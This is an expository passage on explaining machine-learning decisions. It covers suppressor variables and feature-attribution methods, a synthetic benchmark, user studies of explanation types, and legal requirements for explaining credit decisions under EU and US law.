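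Some methods do give the suppressor exactly zero importance in this example. One of them, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), computes how much the average score varies between groups of patients who share a value of the feature. Patients of any given age have an average score of zero, so FIRM gives age no importance. All the methods that give the suppressor zero use the statistics of the training data, including the correlations between features, while most of the others use only the model.

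The property has its own weaknesses. Suppose the class is positive when exactly one of two features, A and B, is 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Neither feature alone gives any information about the class, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both features zero, leaving nothing to explain the decision. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with photographs, where the information may lie in how pixels relate to each other.

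The requirement is also sensitive to very small associations. If the disease were even slightly more common among older people, age would be associated with it, and the requirement would no longer rule out a weight of −0.71. Wilming and colleagues consider such imperfect suppressors more realistic than perfect ones, and concede that it isn't clear how much importance they should get.

### Weights and patterns

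You can't tell from the weights alone whether a feature is a suppressor. The payroll model adds take-home pay and deductions, each with a weight of 1. A school that adds the marks from two unrelated exams uses the same weights, but each mark contributes its own information. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a simple model can't be interpreted without knowing how its training data arose, which contradicts the common view that a weighted sum can be understood just by reading its weights.

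The remedy from 2014 is to translate the weights into a pattern, which shows where the signal appears in the data. For a weighted sum,

pattern for feature j = covariance of feature j with the score

In matrix form, the pattern is the covariance matrix of the features times the list of weights. For the blood pressure model, the variance of x₁ is 1.8, made up of 1 from the class and 0.8 from the noise. The pattern is then

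blood pressure: 1.8 × 0.70 − 0.506 × 0.71 ≈ 0.91

age: 0.506 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.71 ≈ 0

The zero is exact before rounding. The model has subtracted the part of the blood pressure that age could predict, so its score no longer varies with age.

In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to deep networks. They split an input into a signal, which varies with the output, and a distractor, which doesn't. In their two-feature example, the signal appears only in feature 1 and the distractor appears equally in both, so the best weights are 1 and −1. If the distractor's mix of features changes, the weights have to change direction to keep cancelling it, whereas if the signal changes direction, the weights only need rescaling. The distractor therefore mostly determines the direction of the weights.

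A small example illustrates their explanation of why LRP inherits the problem. Let the signal be (1, 0), the distractor (2, 2) and the weights (1, −1), so the input is (3, 2) and the score is 3 − 2 = 1. LRP's basic rule gives contributions of 3 and −2, which include +2 and −2 from the distractor. These cancel in the score but remain in the individual contributions. If the distractor is removed before multiplying by the weights, the contributions are 1 and 0.

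PatternAttribution, one of the two methods they propose, does this at every unit of a network. It is a version of deep Taylor decomposition that takes the estimated distractor as the root. Choosing a reference input for a unit thus becomes a matter of estimating from data what the unit filters out. In VGG16, directions learned from data captured more of the information in the units' inputs than the directions of the weights did, which suggests that units in a real network also spend much of their weight on cancelling distractors. (Klaus-Robert Müller, who helped develop LRP, co-wrote this criticism of it.)

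More recent extensions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, apply patterns to other non-linear models. Haufe and colleagues say that these methods satisfy the association property under well-defined conditions and that they have done better in tests with non-linear data.

### A test with known answers

The benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues uses artificial images whose informative pixels are known. They generated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels, and used 800 for training and 200 for validation.

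Each image is the sum of three parts. The signal, which depends on the class, has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor, which doesn't depend on the class, has blobs in the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covers the whole image. A good model can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left, so the pixels in the upper right are suppressors. The signal's strength ranged from zero to a level at which the models, a logistic regression and a single-layer network, classified almost every image correctly.

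They measured how well each heatmap separated the informative pixels from the rest using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen informative pixel ranks above a randomly chosen uninformative one. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

| Method | Result as the signal gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Patterns, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, FIRM | Close to 1 at the strongest signal |
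| SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME and two permutation methods | Level off at about 0.6 |

LRP and the permutation methods gave the upper right corner, which has no signal, much more importance than the lower left, which has only signal and noise. SHAP had only moderate success, even in a version that accounts for correlations. Most methods highlighted suppressors even at the strongest signal, where the models were almost perfectly accurate.

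However, the design favours the methods that did best. The pattern of a weighted sum estimates the same quantity that the researchers used to define the correct answer, so it was almost certain to succeed on linear data. The results are also a problem for anyone who wants to know what in a particular image speaks for the class, because the heatmaps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution closely matched the average for the whole data set and barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these heatmaps. They don't claim that their numbers apply elsewhere, and recommend simulations with realistic data for each field.

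### True to the model or true to the data

One reply is that an explanation of a model should describe the model, and the blood pressure model does compute with age. If a nurse mistypes a patient's age, the diagnosis can change, and a hospital that had been told age has zero importance would have no warning. The suppressor's contribution is also evidence in one sense. Age alone does not predict the disease, but among patients with the same blood pressure, the older ones are less likely to be ill.

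Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend a similar division of labour for Shapley values. Their example of being true to the model is a lender. They trained a model on LendingClub data to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values than when it used conditional ones. As in the deletion tests on the loan model, this result was guaranteed because the score is a weighted sum.

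Their example of being true to the data is a search for genes. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of these genes plus noise. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional version, which spreads credit over correlated genes, found more of the 40 than the marginal version did. Training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also improved the marginal version's results. This training took seconds, while the preparations for the conditional version took six hours.

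But being "true to the data" in this sense is not the same as having the association property, as the −0.23 for age shows. The gene experiment was unlikely to reveal this, because the simulated response depended only on genes among the model's inputs, plus independent noise, so there was no shared noise for a suppressor to remove. In a real study, a gene that only reflected how a laboratory had handled the samples might help correct the other measurements and so rank high on the list.

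Which kind of truth matters depends on who is asking. Haufe and colleagues describe three people with different needs:

- A developer wants to drop inputs that the model doesn't use. An explanation of the model alone is right for this, and a suppressor has to stay, since dropping age would quadruple the error rate.
- A regulator wants to know whether a hiring model treats people differently because of their sex. A weight on sex could mean that the model exploits a link between sex and job performance in the data. It could also mean that the model removes a difference in some test score that has nothing to do with performance. The weight alone can't settle which it is.
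- A doctor wants to be sure that a model doesn't rely on features without biological relevance, such as a mark that one hospital leaves on its scans. Most methods highlight such a mark and a harmless suppressor in the same way, so the doctor might reject a good model.

They argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions and that no current method serves all three purposes. A scientist looking for the causes of a disease needs at least the association property, and would still have to rule out associations that aren't causal. The 2014 paper makes a similar distinction in brain research. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue has to know where a function originates, so highlighting a region that only helps to cancel noise would be dangerous. The same region is useful in a device that lets paralysed patients communicate through their brain signals, if it makes the readings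 more accurate.

Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that a conventional method highlights and that are also associated with the true class. For the blood pressure model, this leaves blood pressure. The highlighted features that this excludes are worth listing separately, because the model depends on them for some reason other than a direct link to the class. They may be suppressors, like age, or features that matter only in combination, like A and B.

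## Which question do people ask, and which does the law want answered?

Designers who add explanations to a product have to guess what its users will want to know. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience specialists at IBM about the questions they had heard from users. The interviewees' products mostly helped people analyse data or make decisions, in fields such as medicine and supply-chain management.

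The researchers prepared the interviews by identifying nine types of question that existing explanation methods can answer. Four are about the system in general (its training data, output, accuracy and how it reaches decisions), and the other five are about a single decision.

| Question | What the user wants to know | Explanations that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why this input got this prediction | Contributions, rules that guarantee the prediction, counterfactual explanations |
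| Why not? | Why it did not get a different prediction | Counterfactual explanations |
| What if? | What a particular change would do to the prediction | Plots of the prediction against one feature |
| How to be that? | What change, often the smallest, would give a different prediction | Counterfactual explanations, plots |
| How to still be this? | What change, often the largest, would leave the prediction the same | Rules that guarantee the prediction, plots |

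"Why?" is the evidence question, and the last three rows are forms of the change question. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), which builds on this list, pairs feature importance with "Why?" and counterfactual explanations with "How to be that?". But Liao and colleagues also accept counterfactual explanations as answers to "Why?", so a user who asks "Why?" could get an answer to either question.

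The designers often ranked the need to understand a particular decision highest, and users of all their products had asked about it. They ranked questions about changes lower. The researchers collected 170 user questions, and the designers mentioned only three about changes.

In some of the designers' examples, however, people ask "why?" because they want to know what a change would achieve, rather than what speaks for the decision. One designer worked on a tool for managing stock. LIME gave a garment's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would do better. Another said that users need to know why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can't do anything about the weather, but a quick phone call might solve a smaller problem.

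People also tend to ask "why?" after a surprise, and often mean "why not the result I expected?" Several designers complained that the available methods answered only the first question.

The ranking is weak evidence. The researchers put "Why?" and "Why not?" on one card and the three change questions on another, so nobody could rank "Why?" separately. Few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, and users may not ask for something they have never seen. When the interviewers raised the idea, some designers quickly thought of uses for it. The participants were also designers at a single company, and their reports about users were second-hand.

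### Laypeople and chest X-rays

An experiment can test which kind of explanation helps people understand a classifier, whichever kind they say they want. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a network to label chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "healthy". Its labels were correct about 91.7% of the time. They trained a second system to redraw an X-ray so that the classifier would put it in the other class. Pneumonia makes the lungs look cloudy on an X-ray, so the redrawn images had clearer or cloudier lungs than the originals.

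The study had 118 participants, recruited online, and only eight had any experience in healthcare. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, either a LIME map, an LRP heatmap or a counterfactual image. A slider blended the explanation into the original X-ray.

For each of 12 X-rays, participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw it. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A participant who diagnosed pneumonia perfectly and predicted that the classifier would match their diagnoses would therefore have been right only half the time. At the end, participants described what they thought the classifier based its answers on.

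The participants with counterfactual images did best:

- **Predictions.** They predicted the classifier's answers much more accurately. The difference from the LRP group was 1.47 standard deviations, and from the LIME group 1.55. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect.
- **Descriptions.** They were more likely to mention cloudiness or clarity. The differences were 0.85 and 0.66 standard deviations. People who had seen heatmaps often named places instead, such as the abdomen or the spine.
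- **Confidence.** They were more confident in their predictions, but only in the correct ones.
- **Satisfaction.** They were more satisfied with the explanations than either of the other groups.

The LIME group understood the classifier much less well than the counterfactual group did, but the two groups' trust in it was not significantly different. Mertes and colleagues suspect that the LIME group's trust was not justified.

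The large difference in predictions is partly due to the task. A counterfactual image is meant to show the other class, and about 95% of the redrawn images did change the classifier's output. If the redrawn lungs are clearer than the original ones, the original output was almost certainly "pneumonia", so participants could work it out from the direction of the change. A heatmap gives no such clue, because it can highlight the same part of the lungs for either output. The descriptions are better evidence, since participants had to describe what the classifier relied on.

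The study also used a weak version of LRP heatmaps. The researchers applied the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, which can make heatmaps look almost the same for every class. They removed the remaining negative contributions, which had confused people in a pilot study, and also removed LIME's negative values. Participants therefore never saw evidence against the classifier's answer.

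The experiment shows that, for cloudy lungs, laypeople learned more from these counterfactual images than from these heatmaps. Mertes and colleagues, who designed the counterfactual method, expect its advantage to be greatest where texture matters more than location. They also warn that experts might find the redrawn images exaggerated, because the system changes the lungs until the classifier assigns the other class with high confidence.

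The images showed what would change the classifier's decision, but they also helped people say what the classifier uses as evidence. When one feature dominates a model, seeing that feature change is a good way to identify it.

Nobody in this study had to decide what to do, and patients can't use a heatmap to make their lungs less cloudy. The experiment therefore could not test whether people mistake a feature's contribution for advice about what to change. Loan applicants could easily make that mistake, for instance by trying to change whichever feature contributed most.

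### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically judged that she could not be relied on to pay.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer her score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough. It was also puzzling, because her score suggested very good credit.

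A court in Vienna then had to decide what exactly the company must disclose. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value she had received for each factor,
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals matter because a scoring system might, for example, give everyone aged 30 to 39 the same number of points. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

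With this information, the customer could have answered both questions herself, though she would have had to do the calculations. The formula and her values would show what each factor added to her score, and the intervals would show how far her data would have to differ for her to get more points.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice took a different view of what makes an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data (paragraph 58). Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough (paragraph 59). She must be able to understand which of her personal data the decision used, and complexity does not excuse the company from explaining (paragraph 61).

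Paragraph 62 comes closest to naming a type of explanation. It says that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" that information on how far different personal data would have led to a different result is transparent and intelligible enough. Such information answers the change question.

The paragraph permits such an answer but does not require it. "Could" leaves the decision to the Vienna court, and "inter alia" allows other kinds of explanation. The formal ruling at the end repeats the requirement about procedure and principles but doesn't mention different data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate", which sounds slightly more encouraging, but the release is unofficial and not binding.

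A single counterfactual explanation might not be enough either. The invented lender refused the applicant with one missed payment, who scored −2.5. If it told her only that she would have got the loan with 0.83 less debt, she could not tell that it had also used her income, her years in the job and her missed payment. Paragraph 61 seems to require that she be able to tell this. A short list of the data used, showing what change in each would have altered the decision, would fit the judgment better.

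The Court's reason for the right to an explanation also affects which changes are worth mentioning. According to paragraph 55, the main purpose is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A change can be useful for this even if nobody could make it. Suppose the phone customer had learned that she would have received a better score as a man. She could have objected to that even though she could not act on it. Paragraph 62 also concerns what would have led to a different result at the time, not whether the same change would work next month.

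The judgment also limits how far a company can use secrecy to avoid explaining. If Dun & Bradstreet believes some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied people access when a trade secret was at risk.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a separate right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Main elements" sounds more like the evidence question, but the article doesn't specify a method. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and its practical effect may depend on when the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

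### Principal reasons for refusing credit

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the United States credit rules at the time. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refused credit had to give the applicant its "specific reasons", including every principal reason. In practice, notices listed no more than four. The regulation's sample form included reasons such as insufficient income for the amount requested, length of employment and bankruptcy.

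Neither the law nor the regulation defined principal reasons precisely. The official commentary, first published in 1985, suggested two ways to find them. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses only applicants at or slightly above the minimum score.

These methods measure contributions from a reference input, and the choice of reference can decide whether there is any reason to report. In the loan model, a factor's points are its weight times its value. Suppose the applicants who only just qualify have an average income of 5, a debt of 1.2, two years in the job and no missed payments. Their average score is 0.4. The average of all applicants is the same as before, with a score of −4.

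| Factor | Points of the refused applicant | Average points, all applicants | Average points, applicants who just qualify | Single change that would have won approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +4 | +3 | +5 | 2.5 more |
| Debt | −3 | −3 | −3.6 | 0.83 less |
| Years in job | +2.5 | +2 | +1 | 5 more |
| Missed payments | −4 | −4 | 0 | 1 fewer |

She isn't below the average for all applicants on any factor, so the first method gives no reason for refusing her. This can happen because the average applicant would not get a loan from this lender either. The second method gives a sensible answer. Her missed payment puts her 4 points below the applicants who just qualify, and her income puts her 1 point below them.

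Debt isn't a principal reason under either method. Under the second, it counts in her favour, since she owes less than the applicants who just qualify. Yet paying off some of her debt would be enough to get the loan, and in these units it is a smaller change than raising her income. A notice that listed her missed payment and her income would be correct about what counted against her but would not mention the debt.

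The notices could also be vague. The commentary allowed a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. A reason like this doesn't show which direction of change would help, let alone how much change is needed. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders used the two suggested methods.

In their view, principal reasons and counterfactual explanations serve different purposes. A principal reason works like a justification, which an applicant deserves because she should know what the lender held against her. A counterfactual explanation is practical guidance for getting a different decision. The history of the law supports both purposes. When Congress considered the duty to give reasons in the 1970s, a report said that refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".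 An applicant could want to know this to judge the refusal or to improve her chances.

### Changes that a person can make

In the payroll example, one real change altered two entries on the form. Barocas and colleagues argue that advice to loan applicants can fail for the same reason.

The refused applicant could follow the advice to raise her income by 2.5 and still not get the loan. If she finds a new job that pays that much more, the increase adds 2.5 points to her score. But her years in the job drop from five to zero, which lowers her score by 2.5 points, so it stays at −2.5.

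If she keeps her job instead, the recommended increase in income is more than she needs. Suppose her pay rises by 0.5 a year. Each year then adds 0.5 points for income and 0.5 for the extra year in the job. She reaches the threshold after two and a half years, when her income is 5.25 and has risen by only half the recommended amount.

A short explanation can also leave out what the applicant must not change. If the lender mentions only income, she has no reason to suspect that a new job could hurt her application. The lender also can't know what else depends on her choice. She might need the new job for its health insurance, or need the loan next week and have no use for advice that takes two years to follow.

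Other difficulties come from the model:

- **The score may not keep rising.** A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more. Someone who aims for three years and reapplies too late could end up worse off.
- **The lender may retrain the model.** By the time the applicant has made the change, it may no longer be enough. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that lenders should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise and honour it even if the model has changed.
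- **The decision may not be just yes or no.** A lender also sets an interest rate. The change that leads to an expensive loan can be quite different from the one that leads to a cheap loan.

These objections also apply to principal reasons if an applicant treats them as advice. They are weaker against principal reasons used only to justify a refusal, because a past refusal doesn't depend on what the applicant does next.

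### The case against importance weights

Fernández-Loría and colleagues object to the other side of the comparison. They argue that importance weights such as SHAP's do not explain decisions, because a feature can greatly affect the score without affecting the decision. In one of their examples, the features A, B and C are all 1, the system decides "yes" when the score is at least 1, and

score = A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C

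The score is 22. Measured from a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C therefore ranks as the most important feature, even though it never affects the decision. If A or B is 1, the score is high enough without C, and if both are 0, C adds nothing.

Computing the Shapley values for the decision instead of the score gives ½ for A, ½ for B and 0 for C. This correctly shows that C is irrelevant to the decision. The decision follows the rule "A or B", but the rule "A and B" would give the same values.

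The example is convincing as long as the lender uses the score only to approve or refuse a loan. If the lender also used it to set the interest rate, feature C could matter most to the customer. Anyone explaining a decision therefore has to say which decision they mean, such as the approval or the rate.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer to name sets of features that, if changed, would reverse the decision, as they did for the Lending Club applicants. The right values depend on who is asking. A manager who wants to know why the system refused an application may only need to hear that an average income would have changed the decision. For the applicant, the researchers suggest values typical of similar people whose applications succeeded.

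They also recognise that some true explanations are useless as advice. Suppose a system warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack. It may be true that he would not have received the warning if he were a woman, but he can't do much with this information. Their search procedure therefore lets the user assign a penalty to each change. An infinite penalty on changing sex restricts the search to other changes, such as several small improvements in daily habits.

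Barocas and colleagues warn that a search for the easiest changes can hide that a decision depended largely on something a person can't change, such as race. Worse, it can leave applicants believing that they were refused because of things they control. Assigning an infinite cost to changing race would have this effect, although it might look considerate. This matters particularly in the United States, because the law that requires lenders to give reasons is a law against discrimination.

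The conflict is mostly about how a search weights changes to different features, not about counterfactual explanations as such. A lender could search twice. The first search would treat all features alike and show whether changing the applicant's race, or her missed payment, would have altered the decision, which would help her contest it. The second would exclude what she can't change and look for advice to help her apply again. Giving her only the second list and calling it the reason for the refusal would be misleading.

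### Who chooses the explanation

Even an honest lender has to choose among many correct explanations, and Barocas and colleagues see this choice as a source of power for the lender. It could recommend the changes that lead to the most profitable interest rate. An applicant who sees only one explanation can't tell whether they could have gotten a better offer.

To choose the change that would be easiest for the applicant, a lender would need to know about her health, her family and her plans. Collecting this information would invade her privacy, so an attempt to respect her freedom to choose would reduce it in another way.

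The lender could leave the choice to her by offering several explanations or an online tool where she can try different entries. This would answer "what if?" directly, and she could use what she knows about her own life without sharing it with the lender. But with enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model. Lenders that want to keep their models secret, or fear that people will manipulate their entries, are therefore unlikely to allow much exploration.

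Barocas and colleagues propose studying what people do after receiving such explanations, including records of the steps that earlier applicants took before they succeeded. They also suggest that lenders might have a legal duty to explain in the applicant's best interests, similar to the duty lawyers have to their clients.

At a minimum, they want the law to require lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. Disclosure would help the refused applicant understand her notice. If it lists "income", that could mean that she earns less than the people who just qualify, or that earning 2.5 more would have been enough. Both are true of her, but only the second tells her how much more she needed to earn.
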